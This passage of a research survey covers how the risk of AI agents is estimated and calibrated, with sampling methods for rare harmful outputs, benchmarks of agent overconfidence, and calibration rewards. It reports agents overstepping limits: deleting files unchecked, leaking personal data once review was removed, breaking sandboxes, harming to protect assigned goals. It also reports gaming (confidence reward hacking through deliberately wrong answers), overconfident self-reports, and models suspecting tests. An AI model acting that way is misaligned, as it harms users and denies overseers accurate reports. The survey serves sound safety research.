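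To check severity, testers take each of those 60 outages and compute

(F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

This shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, where the actual loss falls within the range of losses above t that the controller forecast for that case. If the forecasts are right, the 60 values spread evenly over the scale. If 45 of them lie above 0.5, large outages tend to be larger than forecast.

Each check misses errors that the other catches. A forecast that gives every loss above t a tenth of its true probability still has the right proportions among those losses, so it passes the severity check but fails the occurrence check. Allen and colleagues also construct a forecaster that predicts the right number of extreme events on average, but in the wrong cases. It passes the occurrence check but fails the severity check, because the largest events occur when it predicted small ones.

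A better model does not automatically have good tail calibration. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tested forecasts of UK wind speed from simple statistical models, neural networks and generative models. All three kinds were poorly calibrated for extreme winds, even the more flexible ones. Changing the training to penalise errors in the tail helped, but made forecasts of ordinary winds worse. Tail calibration also cannot be checked above a high enough threshold, because there are no past events to compare with the forecast.

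### Sampling rare events on purpose

Testers who have a simulator, or can run a language model as often as they like, can oversample rare events instead of waiting for them, then correct their estimates for the oversampling.

Splitting does this by breaking a rare event into stages. Suppose that before an outage the load on a line has to pass several levels, L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_K, where the outage occurs. Then

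P(outage) = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂ | L₁) × … × P(reach L_K | L_{K−1}).

Testers run the simulator many times, save its state whenever a run reaches the next level, and start many new runs from those saved states. With five levels and a 10% chance of passing each, the outage has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Estimating this probability to within 10% by simply repeating the simulation takes about 10 million runs. Under ideal conditions, splitting takes about 4,500 partial runs per level, or 22,500 in all. This gives testers a reference probability for one situation, which they can compare with the controller's own estimate even though the outage never happens on the real grid.

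Language models choose each token, a word or part of a word, partly at random, so the same request can lead to a refusal most of the time and a harmful answer now and then. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose tokens randomly and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

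To avoid needing so many attempts, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sampled answers from that version, and gave each harmful answer a weight:

weight = P(answer | original model) / P(answer | unsafe version).

If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original model, it counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The average of these weights over all samples, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original model would answer harmfully. This method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so about 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

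Sampling from an unsafe version of the model will usually give too low an estimate unless that version produces the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. Weighted ensembles avoid this problem because every token comes from the original model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers, each with an equal share of the total probability. At intervals they group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in harm, and give each group about the same number of continuations. A group that holds 2% of the probability might get 50 continuations, each with a weight of 0.04%. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that turn out harmful. It is correct on average however they group the answers, but bad groups make it very noisy.

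Their results show that efficiency depends heavily on the grouping. For one story prompt, a small model produced a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. The best grouping used the model's internal activity at first and a toxicity score later, and it was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, and with random groups, 91% of runs found no toxic stories. Even with the best grouping, single-run estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, which is larger than the probability itself, so testers would have to average many runs.

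Weighted ensembles have another advantage when people revise their definition of harm. Liu and colleagues loosened the definition of a toxic story after sampling and reused the old samples. Under the loosest definition, the estimates from weighted ensembles were off by 1% to 14%. Estimates from two methods that had steered towards the original definition were about 60% too low.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) achieved the largest reduction in computing, in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They retrained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, then applied the same weights as in importance sampling. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, plain sampling would need about 100 billion rollouts for an error of 10%. When the event was the appearance of a particular rare token, with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, their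 method used on average over 800 times less computing than plain sampling, including the retraining. They aimed for a looser standard than 10% error, namely that 95% of estimates fall within a set factor of the truth, such as ten.

The savings shrink when the event has several parts. The best saving was 35-fold when three given words had to appear in order, and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. For the more common of these events, the method was less efficient than plain sampling. The smaller savings matter for agents because a harmful rollout usually combines several actions, such as gaining access to a system and then deleting its data. Yang and colleagues chose word events because they could compute the true probabilities independently. Nobody has yet verified such estimates for very rare and realistic failures.

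Which method is best also depends on the cost of errors. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, adapted splitting to very small language models and compared it with an older method that tends to overestimate the rarest events. They judged an estimate q against the true probability p with the loss

∫ from p to q of (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. At α = 1.5, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low are penalized about equally, and splitting did at least as well as the older method. At α = 2, which penalizes underestimates more, the older method did better because its errors were overestimates. Parulekar and Liu describe their approach as "not a formal safety-certification method". It samples the model's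 internal states, some of which may not correspond to any text a user could enter.

All these studies measure how often a model produces a certain output. The frequency of harm in the world depends on more than that:

P(harm) = Σ P(situation) × P(output | situation) × P(harm | output, situation).

The sum runs over all situations and outputs, but sampling estimates only the middle factor, and only for situations that testers have thought to try. Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They reduce this problem by extrapolating from many tested requests to untested ones, but only to ones of a similar kind. Sampling also doesn't measure the last factor, the harm an output causes. A command to delete a database does little damage if there is a backup, and a harmful answer may reach someone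 who never acts on it. Most realistic tests also rely on another model to judge which outputs are harmful. If that model wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, an estimate that 1 in 10,000 answers is harmful could consist entirely of its mistakes.

Splitting in a grid simulator comes closer to the target because the simulator includes the consequences, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator.

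### Consistency tests that need no outcomes

Testers can find some errors without observing any harm, by checking whether a system's probabilities fit together. Suppose the grid controller puts the chance of an outage after a switch at 2%. Asked separately, it gives a 10% chance of a storm, a 5% risk of an outage if there is a storm and a 0.5% risk if there isn't. By the law of total probability, the overall risk should be

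0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 0.95%.

At least one of the controller's answers must be wrong, and the testers know this before any line has failed.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) applied this test to seven leading language models in October 2026. Each question came with records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine or the track record of a news source. In separate conversations, the models estimated the probability of an event, the probability of each hidden explanation, and the probability of the event under each explanation. Potash then measured the gap between the direct estimate for the event and the estimate implied by the other answers. He measured it in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where a gap of 0.1 near 50% is about 2.5 percentage points.

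The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than two percentage points for both. The other five models averaged from 0.15 to 0.37. All seven models were nearly consistent on simple calculation questions that stated every number. The gaps tended to be larger when models had to turn verbal descriptions into probabilities or reason through several linked claims. Some models were inconsistent on linked claims even when the question gave every number. Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps.

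Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate unstable answers from conflicting beliefs. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both had an average gap of 0.26. Most of GLM's gap came from changes in wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. The gaps for Gemini, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro persisted across wordings, so repeating the question would not remove them.

For every model, larger gaps went with larger errors against the true probabilities, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly inevitable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A large gap is still a useful warning, since testers can compute it during use, when the true probabilities are unknown. A small gap is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because a controller that puts every risk at zero is perfectly consistent.

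We can learn little about rare harm from the experiment. Potash chose questions whose main probabilities lay between 10% and 90%, and treated any answer below 1% as 1%, so a model that confused 1 in 1,000 with 1 in 100,000 would have shown no gap. For probabilities that small, testers can check estimates against simpler rules. The risk of an outage within an hour can't exceed the risk of one within two hours under the same later policy, and the risk of losing supply to a whole city can't exceed the risk of losing it to any customer.

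## Testing how well current agents judge their own success and risk

A language model will give a probability for almost anything when asked, without special training. Most research on the accuracy of these probabilities looks at agents' estimates of whether they will complete a task, because a programmer's tests can show within minutes whether they did. Fewer studies examine harm, and these mostly record whether agents acted safely, not what risk they stated beforehand.

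### Predicting success at a task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming problems from real software projects. A typical solution changes about 107 lines across four files. For each attempt, a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run it. It gave one estimate before the attempt, when it saw only the task and the existing code, and another afterwards, when it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed code change). In a variant of the review, it was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

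| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after hunting for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Brier score after review | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score after hunting for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score for always stating the actual success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

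All the averages are far too high. The last row shows the score of a forecaster that knows only how often the model succeeds and gives that figure for every task. That score is better than any of these agents achieved.

The agents were also poor at telling good patches from bad ones. Their estimates after review had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Their estimates before the attempt did slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, even though the agents had less information at that point. In one task, the agent initially estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on knowing the exact name of a setting in the Chromium browser. After seeing a plausible patch, the reviewing agent estimated 82%, but the patch failed. With only 100 tasks, however, the overall advantage of the earlier estimates could be due to chance.

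Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates of success when the attempt was a quarter, half and three quarters complete. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, which is below its true success rate. Its confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed, so an operator who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would also stop attempts that would have succeeded. Gemini was an exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the task.

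Hunting for bugs improved calibration for every model, but not always by helping the model tell good patches from bad. It lowered GPT's estimates by 11 percentage points for good patches and 12 for bad ones. A standard statistical correction, which maps stated probabilities to observed frequencies, reduced GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, whereas hunting for bugs reduced it only to 0.30. But GPT's original estimates barely separated good patches from bad, so the corrected estimates must all be close to 35%.

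For Gemini and Claude, hunting for bugs lowered the estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, although this difference too could be due to chance. In one of these tasks, a one-line patch looked sensible but failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The bug hunter gave it 25%, after following the data further and finding that a later step would still drop the new field.

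A second opinion from a different model offered little protection against wrong predictions. Before the attempt, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

The cause of the overconfidence is unclear. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence in agents prompted in three other ways. Their scores helped to rank cases but were too high to use as probabilities. The paper suggests that an agent tends to justify an action once it has committed to it. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kaddour and colleagues asked separate agents to estimate the chance of success, and the Gemini agent gave 99% before anyone had written a patch. Models favouring their own patches doesn't explain it either. In a smaller test, GPT rated its own patches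 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also preferred GPT's patches, and each model was overconfident about both sets.

Stronger models might look better calibrated on the same tasks only because they succeed more often, even if they are no better at judging their own work. These estimates are also about success, not harm, and most of the failed patches would hurt nobody.

### Learning from failure and acting on the estimate

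In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. They warned the models that a wrong prediction could lead to a very serious mistake. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

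In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts for programming tasks, which it could accept or decline. The model earned a dollar for each correct solution and lost a dollar for each incorrect one. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and ran 512 such series. The model could see all earlier contracts and results, and the researchers instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

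No model fully corrected its estimates, and the models' average estimates stayed above 50% even after repeated failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nevertheless learned to decline more contracts. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, and its profits rose, although it had barely improved at picking the right ones. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing.

Barkan and colleagues then checked whether the models' choices fitted their own estimates. For each model, they looked for a cutoff in its estimates above which it accepted contracts, and let the cutoff vary with the money earned so far. These cutoffs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. They also showed that the models were averse to risk, because the models declined some contracts that were profitable by their own estimates.

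This is encouraging for hazard estimates, because an agent that already acts on its probabilities should make better choices if they improve. But better estimates would not be enough for a model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reached roughly the right acceptance rate by combining inflated estimates with a high cutoff. If developers corrected only the estimates, it would decline too often.

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) studied the same link between assessed risk and action in simulated tasks with more at stake: flying a drone in wind, deciding how urgently patients need treatment, and investing money. Six models and 100 people assessed the risk in each situation and then chose how cautiously to act. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated similar levels of risk, it chose the same kind of action 99.7% of the time, compared with 80% for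 Grok 4. Grok 4 was the boldest model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two, while the other five models kept the same order from cautious to bold in all three tasks.

An operator who replaces one model with another therefore can't assume that the same stated risk will lead to the same action. Sun and colleagues measured consistency, not accuracy, so a model could do well on their test while stating the wrong risk every time. Some models were also inconsistent in the risk they stated. When Qwen3-Max repeatedly assessed identical drone flights, the standard deviation of its risk estimates was about half their average.

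In their last experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on 499 longer programming tasks and asked for a new estimate after every tool call, up to 70 per task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the models became familiar with the task. The Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on tasks they would solve than on tasks they would fail, so their estimates at first became better at separating the two and then worse. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

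In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude's confidence fell during a task rather than rose. The two studies used different models and tasks, but who made the estimate may also matter. In Kaddour's study a second agent examined the work for signs of confusion, whereas in Barkan's the agent assessed its own progress. Developers who plan to stop an agent when its confidence falls below a set level need to test the exact setup they will use.

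Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested a GPT-5 agent on AI research, and the agent improved on existing methods in only 1 of 15 runs. The paper lists overconfidence in weak hypotheses among the agent's recurring faults, which suggests that the problem extends beyond writing code.

### Recognising harm and avoiding it

An agent that knows an action is dangerous in general may still fail to notice the danger in a particular case, or notice it and act anyway. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports separate tests of knowledge, identification and execution on 328 cases with simulated tools. In one case, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. In the knowledge test, the model reads a one- or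 two-sentence description of the action and says whether it is risky. In the identification test, the model judges the risk from the full record of the agent's commands. In the execution test, the model takes over just before the risky step and chooses what to do next.

All the models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, passed more than 98% of the knowledge tests. They passed 60–88% of the identification tests but only 5–26% of the execution tests. The gap between identifying a risk and avoiding it was no smaller for more capable models.

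These figures may overstate the gap. Every case was risky, so a model that called everything dangerous would have passed all the knowledge and identification tests. The execution test was much stricter, since an action passed only if another language model gave it the top safety score. Tang and colleagues also selected cases in which agents had already behaved riskily, so the pass rates don't measure how often agents act safely in ordinary work.

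The effects of the remedies are better evidence that the models had knowledge they weren't using. Adding safety instructions raised the average pass rate on the execution test from 14% to 45%. Adding a checker raised it to 69%. The checker ran on the same model as the agent, received a short abstract description of each proposed action and sent risky actions back for revision. If the pass rate measures only safety, though, a checker that rejected every action would also score well.

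Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, dealt with this weakness by including cases in which the agent can safely do what the user asks. They started from 157 records of agents at work in which a risk arose without any attacker. They cut each record off at a critical decision and asked the model for its next thought and action. They also rewrote the records to change one feature at a time:

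- how harmful the action's direct output is
- how many people or systems it touches
- how vulnerable they are
- how much else depends on them
- whether anyone can review the action before it takes effect
- whether anyone can undo it

For example, a request to shut down a computer at midnight is much riskier to carry out if the computer is monitoring a patient in intensive care than if it is running a video editor. The full test has 1,249 items. Shang and colleagues ran 20 models on it and used three language models to judge whether each action was safe.

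The models were much better at taking a safe route to what the user asked for than at stopping when there wasn't one. When a safe route existed, the leading models acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases, and ordinary open-weight models, which anyone can download, in 12–22%. When none existed, the rates rose to 27–40% and 58–83%, respectively. In those cases, the leading models most often proposed an alternative, while the open-weight models more often just carried out the request.

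An agent should be more careful when nobody can review an action before it takes effect. The most worrying result is that when Shang and colleagues removed the review, 45 of 86 cases in which a model had originally acted safely became unsafe. In one scenario, models that had held back from sending customers' personal data to an outside party sent it once the user had approved it in advance and become unavailable. This effect may be partly because asking the user had been the easiest safe action and was no longer possible. Increasing the number of people or systems affected made 14 of 78 safe cases unsafe.

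Models tended to act more safely when their reasoning mentioned the danger, but about half of Llama-3.1-8B's actions were unsafe even when it explicitly described the harm that could follow.

The labels are imperfect, so small differences between models mean little. In a check of 84 actions, which deliberately included disputed ones, a panel of model judges agreed with people on 66. *AURA-Eval* also covers only the next action and does not collect probability estimates. Researchers could use the same cases to test whether an agent's estimate of harm rises, as it should, when nobody can stop a mistake.

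*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) comes closer to checking a probability. It uses 252 situations in which the model's assigned goal conflicts with avoiding harm. For each situation, the experimenters first measured the probability that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave to the harmful option in a forced choice. They then let it respond 30 times using two simulated tools, one that carried out the harm and one that declined. The probability matched the frequency of harmful actions almost perfectly. The match may not hold for agents that can plan freely. It also concerns what the model will choose, not what will happen as a result, so a model could predict perfectly that it will delete a file without knowing whether anyone needs it.

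### Measurements in system cards

System cards are developers' reports on the abilities and risks of new models. Those for Anthropic's Claude models now include tests of "reckless" actions. Anthropic uses this word for actions that ignore common-sense or explicit safety constraints, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, part of an independent summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview.

In one test, Anthropic took records of coding sessions that contained destructive actions and had two models continue from an earlier point. According to the summary's *Claude Code* section, Mythos Preview then acted destructively in roughly 15–25% of cases and the older Claude Opus 4.6 in 40–48%, as judged by a language model. Because Anthropic chose sessions that had already gone wrong, the figures are useful for comparing the two models but greatly overstate how often either is destructive in normal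 use.

Later cards show further improvement. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reported that Mythos 5.2 overstepped its limits in 3.1% of scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to suspect that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

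All these figures are frequencies that the developer measured. They don't show whether the model could have predicted which of its actions would be destructive, as it would need to do to estimate hazards.

### Forecasting outside events

AI systems do much better at forecasting events they have no part in. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI bots on that forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

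The comparison with coding agents is not quite fair. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that the best AI forecasters are usually specialised systems that companies have built around a language model, and that general models are about six months behind them. Matching professionals is also a relative result that combines calibration with discrimination, so it doesn't show that events the bots rate at 1 in 1,000 happen that often.

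Better information may explain part of the difference. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) had language models estimate how often an AI agent would succeed at computer security tasks. Five simulated experts, all played by the same model, received descriptions of other agents and their success rates, and their estimates were averaged. The averages were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points when the mean of the other agents' results was used as the estimate. In one set of tasks, the largest error came when the agent was better than all the agents it was compared with.

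Kaddour's agents had no such record, but they also had the harder task of predicting individual outcomes rather than an overall success rate. A record of past results doesn't always help enough, since Barkan's models remained overconfident even when shown their own failures.

Unlike most forecasting questions, a hazard estimate is also conditional, because it gives the probability of harm if the agent takes a particular action. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts interviewed for the article thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions but expected it to improve gradually.

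Even an accurate answer to a conditional question may not predict the effect of an action. The grid operators' outage records were accurate, but a controller that relied on them and switched at any hour would cause about four times as many outages as it predicted.

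## Training an agent with rewards for accurate probabilities

One likely cause of agents' overconfidence is the way developers train them. In the usual method, a checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer or a completed task and 0 for anything else. Any confidence the model states has no effect on the reward, so training does not reward the model for expressing doubt. This method also encourages guessing, because an answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

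In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model, on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 40% to 63%, but it stated a confidence of 90–100% almost every time, and its AUROC was 0.50, the same as guessing. On six other sets of questions, its accuracy hardly changed, but its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

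Human feedback can make this worse. Developers often ask people to choose between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict the choices, and then train the language model to earn high scores from it. According to *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), Leng and colleagues found in 2024 that such reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence. The reward models may have learned this from raters who like answers that sound sure. Leng and colleagues proposed two ways to correct the reward model, but neither helped much when Bani-Harouni and colleagues tried them on trivia questions. The ECE was 0.33 with one and 0.36 with the other, compared with 0.35 with neither.

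### Why the true probability earns the most

A better reward depends on the stated probability. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let the reward for stating q be 1 − (q − Y)², which is one minus the Brier score. If the true probability is p, the expected reward is

1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The model's estimate q affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals the true probability p and lowers the reward otherwise. If p is 30%, an estimate of 30% earns 0.79 on average, an estimate of 0% earns 0.70, and an estimate of 90% earns 0.43. Calculating the reward requires knowing only whether the event happened, not p. Over many cases, estimates that match the observed frequencies earn the highest average reward.

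Squaring the error is essential. If the reward were 1 − |q − Y|, its expected value would be 1 − p − q(1 − 2p), which is highest at q = 0 whenever p is below 50%. An agent trained to predict harm with this reward would learn to report a 0% chance of harm for every action whose true probability of harm is below 50%.

### RLCR and Rewarding Doubt

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. For each question, the model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program compares the answer with the known one and sets Y to 1 if it is correct. The reward is

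Y − (q − Y)².

A correct answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 20%. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%. The model produces 32 responses to each question, and the training algorithm makes responses that earned more than the average of their group more likely. (There is also a small technical reward for putting each part in the right format.)

If the model states its true chance p of being correct, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model always gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be correct, as well as by reporting that likelihood honestly.

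On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the usual reward, while accuracy was nearly the same at 62%. The AUROC rose to 0.69. The Brier score was 0.21, compared with the 0.24 that stating 62% confidence every time would score, so the model had learned to tell its correct answers from incorrect ones to a modest extent. On the six other sets of questions, the ECE was 0.21, less than half the figure for the usual reward, but stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average.

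Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and when they asked the model trained with the usual reward to write an analysis, its ECE fell only to 0.34. The improvement was smaller for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

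Rewarding Doubt uses the log score to train a model's stated confidence without training its answers. The model first answers a question, and the answer becomes a fixed part of the input. In a separate step, the model states a confidence from 0 to 10, which the program converts to a probability q. The reward is the log score of q, limited so that a confident mistake doesn't bring an infinite penalty. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected reward is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero at q = p, so honesty again earns the highest expected reward.

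Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B in this way on TriviaQA. The ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. On medical exam questions, which the model had not trained on, the ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On common-sense questions, the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, so the model was better at ranking its answers, but its probabilities remained poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.28 before training and 0.29 after.

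### Confidence reward hacking

Rewarding Doubt fixes the answers first so that the model can't change them to suit its confidence. If it could, some reward functions would encourage deliberately wrong answers, because a wrong answer given with zero confidence is a perfect forecast. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

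Suppose developers want calibration badly enough to double the weight of the Brier term in RLCR, so the reward becomes Y − 2(q − Y)². A model with a 30% chance of answering correctly, which honestly says so, now earns

0.30 − 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 = −0.12

on average. If it writes nonsense and states 0%, it earns 0. With the original weight, the honest attempt earns 0.09 and beats the nonsense. Under the doubled weight, deliberate failure pays whenever the chance of success is below 50%. With no reward for correctness at all, it pays unless the model is certain to be right.

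Tan and colleagues proved a condition under which an agent can't gain by making deliberate errors, provided the reward already favours honest probabilities. When the stated confidence is near zero, a correct answer must get at least as much reward as a wrong one. RLCR just meets this condition, because both answers get 0. With the doubled weight, the correct answer gets −1, so the condition isn't met. The log score doesn't meet it no matter how large the reward for correctness is, because the penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. Limiting the range of confidence values can solve this.

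An imaginary quiz helps explain why RLCR is safe. A correct answer earns 1 point, a skipped question earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Someone with a probability p of being right should answer only if p is greater than t. If there are many such quizzes, each with a different t, a single stated confidence q can mean answering every quiz where t is below q. The best choice is then q = p, and becoming more likely to be right can only increase the expected total. Tan and colleagues showed that any reward made by adding up the scores from such quizzes is safe from this kind of hacking. If each quiz has the weight 2(1 − t), the sum is exactly the RLCR reward.

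They then trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards to see whether it would find the loophole. These are its accuracies on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lack the paragraphs needed to answer them:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| RLCR | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| RLCR with doubled Brier term | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

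With the doubled term, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, where the reward most favours giving up. This difference is easy to miss if overall accuracy is rising during training. The same reward did no harm on one set of maths problems but reduced accuracy to almost zero on another. The test shows whether a loophole exists, but not whether the model will learn to exploit it during training.

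Passing the test doesn't guarantee good performance either. One of the safe rewards reduced accuracy on easy problems in the second maths set from 53% to 33%, and the incentives don't explain the drop.

### Scoring every step against the final outcome

Unlike a model that gives one answer with one confidence, an agent takes many steps, and it may be impossible to say whether any single step was correct because there are usually several ways to complete a task. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026), Hathidara therefore scored the confidence at every step against the final outcome of the rollout. The paper is the closest test so far of how these rewards work for agents.

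The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B and performed household tasks in ALFWorld, the text-based simulation mentioned earlier. At each step it chose an action and then stated, from 0 to 100, its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. Each round of training used four tasks with six attempts at each, of up to 30 steps. If an attempt succeeded, every step in it received the label Y = 1, and otherwise every step received Y = 0. The training signal for a step was

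(Y − average Y of the six attempts) + (r − average r of the six attempts),

where r was mainly the Brier reward for that step's confidence. The first part encourages success and the second encourages accurate confidence.

Hathidara trained four versions of the agent, with one training run each, and tested them on 128 new tasks. The expected calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The agents completed the task in 19–20% of their attempts, about the same as before training.

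Much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Before training, the agent's average confidence was 48%, although only 6% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. (The share of attempts that succeeded was higher than 6%, because failed attempts take more steps.) After training, average confidence was 8–16%. The trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054, and a forecaster that always stated the base rate would have scored in the same range.

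The remaining ECE may be partly due to an extra term in the reward. All four versions had one, intended to stop confidence from collapsing to 0 or 100%. In the simplest version, the term was 0.4q(1 − q), which is largest at 50%. Adding it to the Brier reward moves the best statement from p to

q = (p + 0.2) / 1.4.

An agent certain to fail would therefore earn the most reward by stating a 14% chance of success. The two versions with this term ended with an average confidence of 16% and an ECE of about 0.11, while the two with a different term ended with an average confidence of about 8% and an ECE of about 0.05. Hathidara did not train an acting agent with the Brier reward alone, so we can't tell whether either term was necessary.

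### Which tasks and which attempts

To find out what the agents had learned besides the base rate, Hathidara compared their confidence during successful and failed attempts. An ordinary AUROC over all steps is misleading because failed attempts last longer. A rule that only lowers its confidence at each step scores at least 0.82, and none of the trained agents did better. In the first three steps, however, the rule is no better than guessing, so a higher AUROC there must reflect something about the task or the attempt.

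Hathidara then separated the two. The comparison between tasks gives every step the average confidence for its task, so it measures only whether the agent's confidence is lower on tasks that are harder for it. To measure whether confidence is also lower when a particular attempt is going wrong, the comparison within tasks contrasts successful and failed attempts at the same task.

| AUROC | Before training | After training |
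|---|---|---|
| All attempts, first step | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| All attempts, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Within tasks, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

With training, the agents became better at recognising which tasks they would fail, and recognised this earlier in a task. In a check on 64 tasks, with the agent set to always choose its most likely output, the untrained agent's first estimate was exactly 50% on every task. After training, its first estimate varied with the task. A control agent that received no reward for calibration showed hardly any of this improvement.

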